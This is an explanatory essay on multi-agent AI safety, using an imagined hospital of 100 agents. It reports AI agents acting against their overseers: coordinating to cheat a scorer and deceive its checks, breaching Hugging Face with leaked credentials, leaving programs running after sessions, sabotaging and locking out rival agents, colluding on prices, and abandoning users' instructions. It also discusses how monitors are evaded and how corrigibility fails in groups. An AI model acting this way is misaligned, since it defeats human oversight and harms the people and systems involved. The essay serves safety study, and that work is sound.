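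The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task without exploiting anything. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have earned full marks by submitting their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. In the attack, they used login credentials they had found exposed on the internet and weaknesses in the company's systems.

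Normally an agent's knowledge disappears when its run ends, but the board let agents pass it on. About ten hours after the first message, the agent that had started the board met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. It sent its notes to the newcomer, which later coordinated hundreds of other agents. Some agents left small programs that reported on the scorer after the agents had stopped running. A technical fault occasionally reset agents to an earlier state and wiped their recent memory, but their messages stayed on the board, and they began to back up their notes there.

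Deleting a board stopped the messages only briefly. On 6 July, after an outage, OpenAI replaced the server, which erased an earlier message board. It restarted its tests the next day, and by the afternoon of 8 July agents were exchanging messages again. METR doesn't report that any message survived, so similar models with similar tasks and a similar shared server probably invented the board a second time. A rollback at the hospital carries the same risk if nothing else changes.

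The agents influenced one another's choices too. Anderson cites one that justified continuing the attack by "peers doing it". Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% on 11 July, after one had shown that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. But this doesn't prove that they were copying one another, since each might have reacted independently to the news that an attack could work. METR had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The reasons included getting information about the scorer (97 agents), carrying out an assignment from another agent (25), and helping peers or the group (21). An agent could have several reasons, and METR did not check the classification in detail.

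Social pressure is easier to see in the experiments that agents ran on themselves. Some tests of the scorer or the target programs were likely to make the agent running them fail its own task. One agent promised to run such a test, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word because the result would "save hundreds", and the first agent apparently ran the test. In a different case, the group restrained an agent that had found a way to email the owner of a private dataset. The agent worried that this would be manipulative and asked the board for consent or a veto, and the agents did not send the email.

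That exchange also shows how an agent could accept the board's approval in place of a person's. Another agent had obtained credentials for a cloud service and concluded that it was free to explore because nobody on the board had forbidden their use. In the hospital, an agent might similarly conclude that it may delete a booking because none of its 99 colleagues had objected.

Sharing can also spread a rare failure to every agent. Suppose 700 agents each have a 0.5% chance of finding a way into a company's servers. If they work separately, three or four succeed on average. If they share what they find, a single success gives all 700 the method, and the chance of at least one success is 97%. Testing agents one at a time would reveal only the 0.5% chance.

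### Were these agents safe to begin with?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models in the test ran under reduced safeguards. According to Anderson, OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring for these evaluations and used models that refused fewer cyberattack requests. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. METR thinks those filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions, and OpenAI claims in its technical report on the incident that its production guardrails would have detected the attack as unsafe.

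The agents on the board were not a fair sample either. Most had arrived while looking for a way to cheat. They made up at most about 6% of all the agents launched, assuming "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. Anderson points out that such agents may have been easy to influence because the board gave them an excuse for what they were already doing.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that before the incident, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026).

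The incident therefore shows that agents which already misbehave can become far more dangerous together. It is weaker evidence that safe agents can form an unsafe group, because these agents were not safe. Nobody has published a comparison of the same agents doing the same tasks without a way to communicate, so we also don't know how many would have attacked Hugging Face on their own. The UK AI Security Institute reported that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs, using accounts that other agents had created. As Anderson notes, this report has similar limits. Controlled studies and theory are more useful for judging whether safe agents can form an unsafe group.

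### Agents that would each wait for a person

One of the most important safety properties is corrigibility, which includes waiting for a person's approval before doing something risky. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents that would each wait when alone may not wait when together.

They start from an older model with a single agent. The agent can act at once, wait for a person to approve or stop the action, or switch itself off. An agent that is unsure whether its action would do harm has a good reason to wait, because a sensible person will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Agrawal and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it expects to do at least as well by waiting as by either alternative:

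$$u(\text{wait})\ge\max\{u(\text{act}),\,u(\text{off})\}.$$

In their example, two countries each have an AI system that responds to cyberattacks, and both systems detect a threat to undersea cables. The table gives the first system's payoff followed by the second's.

| | Second acts | Second waits | Second is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| First waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
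| First is off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the second system is off, the first gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it waits. If it expects the second to wait, it gets 6 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it also waits. But if it expects the second to act, it gets 2 by waiting and 3 by acting, so it acts. The second system faces the same payoffs. There are therefore two stable outcomes (Nash equilibria, in which neither system gains by changing its choice alone). In one, both wait and get 6 each. In the other, both act and get 3 each, although each would have waited if it had been the only system.

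This doesn't mean that the bad outcome will happen. If the first system thinks the second will wait with probability $p$ and will otherwise act, waiting is better when

$$6p+2(1-p)>4p+3(1-p),$$

which means $p>1/3$. With two systems, a little trust is enough. It could take much more in a large group. Suppose the hospital's 100 agents face these payoffs, and a single agent that acts early is enough to spoil waiting for all the others. If an agent thinks each of the other 99 will wait with probability 99%, the chance that all of them wait is 37%, and it waits too. If it thinks each will wait with probability 98%, the chance is only 14%, and it acts. This is an extension of the example, and Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether the problem gets worse in larger groups.

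Rivalry between countries makes this failure easy to understand, but corrigibility can also break down when everyone wants the same result. In the paper's main model, both agents and the person receive the same payoff. Each agent has an estimate $\mu$ of how valuable its action is, with uncertainty $\sigma$, and $\beta$ measures how erratic the person's decisions are. An agent on its own waits if

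$$|\mu|\le\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

With $\sigma$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1, the agent waits when its estimate lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Above 0.5, it is confident enough in the action to proceed rather than risk a mistaken refusal. Below −0.5, it switches itself off.

If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, agents that are corrigible alone are also corrigible as a group. But suppose one hospital agent adds evening appointments while another arranges evening transport, and doing both is worth 0.15 more than the sum. The transport agent values its action at 0.4, so alone it would wait. If it expects the other agent to act, it values its action at 0.55 and no longer waits.

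Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" because slight departures from it can break the result, but they matter only when an agent is close to its limit. If the transport agent valued its action at 0.2, the bonus would raise that value to 0.35 and the agent would still wait. The theorem proves that corrigibility can fail in a group, but not that it usually will, and the paper includes no experiments with language models. An agent that asks for approval out of habit, without calculating what it gains, might keep asking regardless of what it expects from others.

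The result is a good argument for enforcing important waits from outside the agents. If the database blocks unsigned deletions, the agents can't act alone. In the table of payoffs, each system can then only wait or switch off, and waiting is always better. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, instead work out what an agent would have to believe about the person and the situation to keep asking for supervision when another agent is an adversary. It is harder for a hospital to guarantee those beliefs than to guarantee a database rule.

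*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that agents may learn to avoid situations in which people interrupt them, both from their own interruptions and from one another's. Suppose the hospital's staff often stop agents that merge patient records during the day. If every agent can read the log of these interruptions, even agents that nobody has stopped may learn to merge records at night.

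### Group habits that no member has

A group can also have preferences that its members don't show individually. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had pairs of agents repeatedly choose names from a list and rewarded them when both chose the same one. Each agent knew only about its own recent exchanges, yet the population settled on a shared name. The population chose some names more often than expected by chance, even when agents tested individually showed no preference between them.

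Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose 50 of the hospital's 100 agents use one wording for a reminder and 50 use another. Whenever two agents with different wordings work together, one switches to the other's. If both are equally likely to switch, each wording becomes universal half the time. But if the first wording wins 51% of these disagreements, it becomes universal in about 88% of collectives. An engineer who asks a new agent to choose a wording sees no preference, because the slight bias appears only after a disagreement. Even an engineer who knew to test disagreements would need around 10,000 trials to distinguish 51% from 50% reliably.

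Which convention wins matters little when the agents are choosing between two good wordings, but much more when they are settling whether to confirm a cancellation with the patient or with a relative. Ashery and colleagues also found that a large enough committed minority, agents that keep choosing an alternative whatever the others do, could overturn an established convention. An attacker might therefore change how the whole collective behaves by controlling only some of the agents. The hospital could make this harder by fixing important conventions in its instructions instead of leaving the agents to settle them.

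Dividing up work may also weaken ethical restraint. Anderson relays a finding by Shen and colleagues that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same underlying model acting alone. This comparison separates the effect of the organisation from that of the model. One plausible explanation is that each agent sees too little of a decision to object to it. In the hospital, for example, one agent could list the patients least likely to complain, a second could choose appointments to cancel from that list, and a third could send polite apologies. A single agent doing the whole job would have more chance to notice that patients were losing appointments because they were unlikely to complain.

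People can exploit the same weakness deliberately. In 2025 a hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Claude to break an espionage campaign into subtasks that looked harmless, then had other copies of Claude carry them out. Anthropic's monitoring did not detect that the subtasks were parts of an attack. Each copy might have refused the complete plan, but refusals are little help if no agent in the group sees the whole plan.

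### Harmless tasks that conflict

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a clearer case of ordinary tasks leading to harm. In each run, three copies of the same model were told to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. The researchers watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

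The agents quickly assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised harmful code as another agent's work. No user had asked for anything harmful, and a test with only one agent would have revealed none of this.

In some runs one agent locked out the others, and in some all but one gave up. In others, the agents realised they had conflicting instructions, apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide. The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, mostly ended the conflict by force or never settled it. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, although in some of them an agent first locked out the others and later reversed this. Anthropic concludes that greater ability does not automatically make a model more cooperative, and may simply let it use force sooner.

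Agents can also agree to a truce without consulting their users. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to hold a contest and keep the version that performed best. The agent working in the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. This was better than sabotage, but the three users might have preferred to decide for themselves which version to keep.

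The experiment is a poor guide to how often such conflicts occur, because its setting was artificial. Each agent had wide powers over a shared machine and no instructions for meeting another agent. Still, many of the precautions it suggests are simple. The hospital could deny agents the power to disable one another, record which agent is responsible for each clinic's timetable, and tell agents to stop and ask a person when they receive incompatible instructions.

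### How easily bad behaviour spreads

Some evidence is more reassuring. Anderson reports that Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how misaligned ideas and behaviour spread from agent to agent, and found the risks easy to mitigate for now. Anderson offers a less comforting interpretation of this result, which is that researchers may find it hard to simulate the ideas that would arise and spread in a real group.

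Countermeasures can work well even if they are imperfect. Suppose each hospital agent that adopts a bad procedure passes it on to three others. If a filter blocks 80% of these transfers, each affected agent passes the procedure on to only 0.6 others on average. One original case then leads to about 2.5 cases in total, including the first, before the spread stops. The filter needs to block just over two thirds of transfers to stop the spread.

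But a filter can block only what it detects. Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) studied influence through subliminal associations, in which a message affects the model that receives it but contains nothing a reader would identify as harmful. Anderson considers this much harder to filter or monitor. In the hospital's case, the filter might block 80% of openly harmful procedures but none of the subliminal influence, which would still reach three agents at a time.

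These findings are compatible because they concern different ways of spreading. The hospital could reduce both risks by limiting how much its agents can send one another. If two booking agents exchange forms with ten fields and four options in each field, each form can carry at most 20 bits of information, while a page of ordinary text can carry thousands. Forms would not suit every task, and an agent could still give a wrong answer, but forms leave much less room for hidden influence.

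Agents can also be influenced by something they all share. Anderson warns that a document or website might push many copies of a model towards the same bad behaviour at once, even if they never communicate. Anthropic has seen copies of one model make very similar choices. In a project with 30 agents, 18 independently gave their copy of the code the same name. Many copies could make the same harmful choice in this way, and filtering messages between them would not prevent it.

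### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues (2025), divides group failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents want the same outcome but fail to work together. In conflict, their goals differ and they harm one another or the people around them. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to act independently, as the agents in ExploitGym did when they worked together to cheat.

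Anthropic's experiments include all three. Agents using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 miscoordinated when asked to build a computer game in groups. They proposed hundreds of changes to the code and left most of them unmerged, often because the changes clashed. Groups using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview largely avoided the problem by barely touching one another's files. The three agents rewriting one program in different languages were in conflict. Agents that set prices in a simulated market colluded almost immediately when they had a private channel, then matched one another's prices through public listings when they had none.

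Training against one of these failures can make another worse. Developers train agents to work under a coordinating agent because this reduces miscoordination, but an agent that has learned to accept assignments may also accept one from a group that is cheating. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes such training was an important reason its agents deferred to others in July.

Developers could instead train agents to resist pressure from other agents. But an agent that holds firmly to its own goal may also be less willing to give way to a colleague or accept correction from a person. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained models against hostile agents, the models lied and formed cartels in a simulated vending business. According to Anderson, this behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left out both that training and some business training for Opus 4.8, so we can't tell how much each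 contributed.

Rewarding each agent for its own contribution would discourage it from relying on others to do the work. It would also encourage agents to claim too much credit, or to hide their methods so that nobody could copy them. A reward for short messages would let agents coordinate with less communication but might produce messages that people can't read.

Two further experiments by Anthropic show why agents need judgement about whom to trust. More suspicion helps in one of them, where an agent had to choose between routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The liar's reports eventually contradicted the others, so a careful agent could work out which scout to ignore. When the liar lied most often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

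In the other experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong one, but each agent also knew something the others didn't, and together these private facts pointed to the right one. An agent that had all the facts was right almost every time. Across 400 attempts per model, groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups using the other models only 17–36%. To do better, agents would have to speak up against the apparent consensus and believe a colleague who did so. Making all agents more suspicious would probably help them with the lying scout but make these group decisions worse.

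Suppose the hospital's agents send one another 1,000 requests a week, of which 950 are sound and 50 would harm a patient. If the agents follow 90% of each kind, they carry out 855 sound requests and 45 harmful ones. Training them to follow only half of each kind would prevent 20 harmful actions but lose 380 useful ones. If they could learn to follow 95% of sound requests and only 5% of harmful ones, they would carry out about 900 useful actions and two or three harmful ones. To do this, they would need information that helps them tell the requests apart, such as a record of which requests have a patient's consent.

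### Which safety properties carry over

A rule about individual actions can carry over from each agent to the group. If no agent performs a forbidden action, the group doesn't either, because everything the group does is done by one of its members. The database's block on unsigned deletions is one such rule.

The reasoning that safe agents make a safe collective fails for properties that depend on the combined result of many actions. It also fails for habits that depend on circumstances, because other agents are part of those circumstances. For example, an agent that waits when alone may stop waiting when it expects others to act.

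| What the engineers know about each agent | Does it hold for the group? |
|---|---|
| It cannot delete a booking without a signature | Yes, if the block covers every way to delete one |
| It sends at most 10 requests a second to the database | No, 100 agents may send 1,000 a second |
| It waits for approval when working alone | Only under certain conditions, such as additive payoffs |
| It refuses harmful requests | Not if somebody can split a request into harmless-looking parts |
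| It has no preference between two conventions | No, the group may still develop a strong one |
| It is harmless when pursuing its own task | Not if another agent's task conflicts with it |
| It cannot break into the database by itself | No, agents can share tools and discoveries |

Limits on quantities are the easiest to fix, because the hospital can set a total for the whole collective, as it does with its change budget. Without a total, agents that each behave sensibly can together overwhelm a shared service. When Anthropic's agents had to compete for a limited system with no other way to coordinate, they made 2.4 million job requests in one run, and the system accepted only 117.

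Setting a limit on what a group can work out is harder. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266, while agents working separately found 21. The comparison favors the group because it used about four times as much text and could search more widely. In the parts of the code that both methods searched, they found flaws at a similar rate for the amount of text used. But the two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so tests of separate agents would have missed most of what the group could find.

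Agents that share discoveries may find a way around even the database block. In July, OpenAI's agents eventually gained administrator access to the server that carried their messages. Before relying on its block, the hospital should therefore let all 100 agents try together to get past it on a copy of the database.

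## Can overseers keep up with a system that keeps changing?

Whichever mix of the five views the hospital adopts, someone has to notice when its agents go wrong. Suppose the agents still propose 2,000 changes a week to their library. Checking one change thoroughly, including how it fits with the existing procedures, takes 24 minutes, so a reviewer working 40 hours a week can check 100. If one of that week's changes is harmful, a reviewer who picks changes at random has a 5% chance of seeing it. Checking all 2,000 would take 20 reviewers.

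### Screening before review

An automatic screen, such as a language model that checks every change and flags suspicious ones, improves these odds. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful changes and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The reviewer then receives about 40 harmless changes a week, which take 16 hours to read, and the chance that a harmful change reaches her rises from 5% to 90%. Sheth and colleagues recommend such layered review, in which cheap monitors check every change and pass doubtful cases to more capable or more expensive supervisors.

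But only one alarm in 45 is genuine, and a reviewer who has just dismissed 44 false alarms may not read the next one carefully. If the reviewer recognises a harmful change 80% of the time, the overall detection rate drops to 72%. With one harmful change a week, the screen also misses about five a year, and these stay in the library. The engineers should therefore rerun each improved screen over the whole library, not just new proposals.

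More layers of screening can handle more changes, but they can also miss more harmful ones. If the agents proposed 20,000 changes a week, the same screen would raise 400 false alarms, four times what the reviewer can read. A slower, more expensive model could read the alarms first and dismiss 90% of the false ones, bringing them back to 40. If it also dismissed 5% of the genuine ones, the share of harmful changes that reach the reviewer would fall from 90% to 85.5%.

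The 90% also depends on the tests behind it, which use kinds of harmful change the engineers already know. Suppose the agents learn to merge patient records and the screen catches only 30% of harmful merges. If half of all harmful changes now involve merging, the screen's overall catch rate drops to 60%. The engineers could easily overlook this, because the screen still raises about 41 alarms a week. The reviewer also has time to read 59 unflagged changes a week, but she would find a missed harmful change only about once in 83 weeks. Writing 50 harmful merges and running the screen on them in a copy of the system would reveal the problem much sooner, because the screen would catch only about 15.

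### Shared blind spots

A second screen can catch what another misses, if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 10% of harmful changes. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. If their errors are identical, both miss 10%, and the extra screen adds nothing. In general, if each misses a share $m$ and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses,

$$\text{share missed by both}=m^2+\rho\,m(1-m).$$

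With $m=0.1$ and $\rho=0.5$, the two screens together miss 5.5%. Independent screens would also raise more false alarms, about 79 a week, but the reviewer could still read them all.

Two screens built on the same model are likely to fail together. Anderson recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different family, though he says this is less common. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that developers often build monitors from their own internal models.

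Models from different families may still make many of the same mistakes, since their developers train them on much of the same public text. Anderson gives no figure for the correlation, so the hospital would have to measure it. If it ran both screens on 1,000 harmful changes written as a test, about 10 would get past both screens if their errors were independent, and about 100 if their errors were identical.

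Even very different models will miss the same harm if neither is given enough of it to detect. Anderson reports that Makins and colleagues found that monitoring each agent's record separately fails when someone has split a harmful task among several agents. So the screen needs to compare changes with each other as well as read them individually. But 2,000 changes make almost two million pairs, so the hospital would have to compare only changes that affect the same records or procedures.

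### Overseers that learn too

Old tests stop covering what the system does, so Sheth and colleagues suggest overseers that keep learning alongside it, which they think might themselves be open-ended. The hospital could retrain its screen every month on the reviewer's decisions. But the reviewer mostly sees changes the screen has flagged, so a kind of harm the screen never flags would rarely enter the training data.

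Retraining could also make the screen raise too few alarms. In a year the reviewer would label about 2,080 alarms false and 47 genuine. A new version that raised no alarms would match her labels in 98% of those cases, so the engineers should score missed harm separately from false alarms.

An overseer that changes needs its own update gate. For example, the hospital could set aside 200 harmful changes that the screen never trains on, and reject an update to the screen if the number it catches falls from 180 to 150. This would show whether the screen had forgotten how to catch harmful changes it used to catch, but not whether it could recognise new kinds. To test that, people would have to write new cases, perhaps 50 a month. Sheth and colleagues similarly want safety benchmarks to change along with the system they test.

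The engineers should also run the old and new versions of the screen on the same week's changes. If the old version raises 41 alarms and the new one raises 20, the drop comes from the screen and isn't evidence that the agents are behaving better.

Adding more models to check the screen would always leave the hospital with one that nobody checks. It makes more sense to end the chain of checks with people and with parts that rarely change, such as the database's block on unsigned deletions. People need only about 20 hours a month to review 50 cases. The screen should also keep its notes outside the agents' library. Anderson regards it as an open question whether misaligned ideas that spread among agents could reach their monitors.

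### Why passing a monitor should not earn a reward

Rewarding agents when the screen finds nothing wrong with their work can make the screen less useful, even if nobody changes it. Suppose the agents make 100 harmful changes a year, of which the screen can recognise 90. The hospital then retrains them, rewarding every change that passes. Training removes 95% of the recognisable kind, because those changes lose the reward. The agents still get the full reward for the other 10, so training gives them no reason to stop making those. If such changes also save time, they may rise to 20.

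The training cuts harmful changes from 100 to about 25, but it cuts the screen's alarms from 90 to about 5. The screen now catches less than a fifth of the remaining harmful changes, so the low number of alarms makes the agents look much safer than they are. This can happen even if no agent wants to deceive anyone.

Anderson argues that adding another language model as a grader will not solve the problem, because the pressure remains as long as the bad behaviour brings a high reward. The hospital would do better to stop rewarding speed where speed causes harm. It could also keep one screen out of training and use it only to decide what to investigate. But if the engineers retrain the agents until that screen also flags nothing, they are selecting for whatever it misses.

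The same incentive affects monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If graders mark down suspicious reasoning during training, a model may learn to write reasoning that looks innocent. Laboratories say they now use graders that do not see the reasoning.

This precaution may not be enough. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), a study from OpenAI, examines how well models perform without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control the reasoning they do write. Models that predict text better tend to do more without written reasoning, and both reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over it. These are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but the study concludes that as models become more intelligent, they will become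 harder to monitor through their reasoning. The result about model-generated data is particularly relevant to a collective that retrains on its own output.

### What laboratories had done by December 2026

OpenAI ran the tests behind the Hugging Face attack without monitoring. By 18 November, it said it monitored all tool use inside the company and most of the settings in which it deploys models. METR, an outside group, found that in July only about 75–94% of the traffic from OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. If harm were equally common in the rest of the traffic, a monitor that caught 90% of the harm in the eligible traffic would catch about 68–85% of the total.

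Organisations that use agents may be further behind than the laboratories. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that regulators assume banks and healthcare providers have monitoring systems that they don't yet have.

Outsiders can't easily tell how consistently laboratories keep models' reasoning away from graders. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a project that should provide some evidence, in which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training gives models an incentive to undermine controls, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo announced the project on 16 November, so it was far from finished in December.

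Embedded evaluators are the newest of these measures. METR had already run a shorter exercise, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". The team has six members, with office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic can't veto the findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

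METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust. Outside reviewers can still disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic describes the work on acceleration as separate from the embedded programme, and the same is probably true of the review.

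OpenAI's programme is narrower. The company signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each to study particular questions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers examine models during training, which is useful but closer to contract work than to an audit.

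Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but says it does not meet Altman's commitment. He also quotes a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitors again, which could show whether coverage has improved since July.

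### Evaluating a collective under the law

Much of the law still focuses on single models. An opinion article in Social Europe argues that this is true of the EU AI Act's rules for the most advanced general-purpose models, which centre on evaluating the model, testing it against attacks and reducing the risks it poses. The article compares this to bank regulation before the financial crisis, when regulators examined individual banks but not the system they formed. It does not analyse the Act's wording, and a regulator might read a duty to reduce systemic risk as covering what many copies of a model do together. But the model's developer may never see the hospital's library, and so could hardly evaluate how the agents have changed.

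Testing a model once before release would not be enough even for a single agent. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, and that many depend on the controls around the model. For a deployed collective, a law would first have to define what the evaluator is testing. In the hospital, the test would have to cover the agents, their library, their tools and the connections between them. If some agents belong to the insurer or local surgeries, no single owner could supply all of this, so the law might have to require every owner to take part.

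The evaluator would then have to test the agents together on a copy of the system, with messaging switched on. Sheth and colleagues want such tests to cover the whole process as it develops, including rare events and hostile conditions. If an evaluation takes two weeks and the library keeps changing, the result will apply to a version up to 4,000 changes out of date. The hospital could pause learning during the test, or let the certificate lapse under the same conditions as its safety case.

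Someone must also be responsible for acting on the result. An article in the National Law Review proposes that companies name a senior person who answers for each highly autonomous system and has the authority to pause it, as American brokerage firms name supervisors for their automated trading. It also suggests documented human approval before a model modifies itself. Applying this to every entry in the hospital's library would require the 20 reviewers, so the hospital would need to reserve individual approval for risky changes. The law would also have to define when a failed test becomes an emergency. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for this, even among the companies that build the models.

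### Two answers

Optimists think people can adapt familiar methods of supervision. According to Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, many techniques for supervising people also work on agents, and some work better. For example, a hospital can test an agent on 1,000 staged cancellations before each shift, which would be impossible with a receptionist. The article acknowledges that some organisations will supervise their agents badly and that everyone will have to learn by trial and error. Automatic screens should also improve, since better models can make better monitors.

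Pessimists doubt that the monitors will improve fast enough. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. Social Europe adds that control may erode through many sensible decisions to delegate, until the people with authority to intervene no longer understand the system well enough to do so.

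The arithmetic supports each side on a different point. Suppose weekly changes double every year for three years, from 2,000 to 16,000, and one in 2,000 is still harmful. The reviewer can cope if the screen's false alarm rate falls from 2% to about 0.6%. But to keep missed harmful changes at five a year, the screen's miss rate would also have to fall from 10% to 1.25%, even though the new changes would be unlike any it had processed before. Automation can therefore save the reviewer's time more easily than it can limit total harm.

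A change budget makes the problem much easier because the screen has to handle only as many changes as the engineers allow. A hospital can reasonably accept slower learning in return. The pessimists have a stronger case about frontier companies, whose pace depends partly on their rivals. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, even though its chief executive had called for the industry to slow down.

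## Would concern for people survive competition among agents?

Competition can change agents as well as the companies that build them. An operator that needs more agents will usually copy the ones that do well, and agents adopt procedures from other agents that succeeded. Both are examples of selection, which is any process that keeps or copies some agents, behaviours or ideas more than others. If concern for people takes time or money, selection may gradually remove it without anyone intending it.

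Suppose 90 of the hospital's 100 agents phone patients before moving their appointments. The calls take time, so these agents finish fewer requests, and in each round the hospital copies them 5% less often than the agents that don't phone. If $x_n$ is the share of agents that phone after $n$ rounds, then

$$\frac{x_n}{1-x_n}=\frac{x_0}{1-x_0}\times 0.95^n.$$

The agents that phone start as 90% of the population. After 43 rounds they make up less than half, and after 50 rounds about 41%.

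A small correction can offset this if it starts early. To keep the share at 90%, the engineers would have to change the habits of about one agent every two rounds. The 5% also depends on what the hospital counts. An agent that phones might complete 95 requests and lose no appointments, while one that doesn't phone completes 100 and loses two. The agent that phones then scores higher if each lost appointment subtracts more than 2.5 points. If the hospital detects only half of the losses, the penalty has to exceed 5 points.

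### An economy of farming agents

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies this kind of pressure in a simulated economy of 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops. OpenAI's language model gpt-6-luna makes each farm's decisions by following that farm's constitution, a list of up to ten principles in plain English. The constitution is also the farm's only memory.

In each round, a farm first chooses between two kinds of seed, whose yields it must learn from experience. It then meets a farm with the other crop. Each can see what the other's constitution commits it to, and the two can make beer if both agree to trade. Finally, each farm decides how much of its beer to give to people and how much to invest in expansion. Forty farms die every round, and a surviving farm's chance of taking over an empty place is proportional to its investment. The new farm inherits the winner's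 constitution.

A farm that gives away half its beer invests half as much as one that keeps everything, so it wins half as many new farms. Leaving chance aside, farms that share nothing would grow from 1% of the population to a majority in about 15 rounds.

Constitutions also change between rounds. Each farm has a 25% chance that the model will rewrite one principle from scratch, using only the events of the last round. Every farm then revises its whole list to add what it has learned, mostly about seeds.

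Chassang compared four starting constitutions. All of them tell farms to avoid rotten seeds and, at least when dealing with partners that share, to return half of their beer to people.

- The altruist trades with anyone.
- The altruistic enforcer also refuses partners that don't commit to returning at least 40%.
- The norm enforcer also refuses partners that aren't selective about their own partners.
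- The pragmatic norm enforcer relaxes these rules when sharing becomes rare.

Each constitution went through ten runs of 100 rounds.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer returned to people | Beer returned to people | Total beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99.1% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 91.8% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76.3% |
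| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 76.5% |

Enforcement slowed the decline but did not stop it. In the last 20 rounds, farms descended from the first three constitutions returned only about 6% of their beer. They rarely became openly selfish, but their commitments to people weakened, became conditional, or were replaced by notes about seeds. Norm enforcers kept the share going to people higher than plain enforcers did, but they refused so many trades that people received hardly any more beer.

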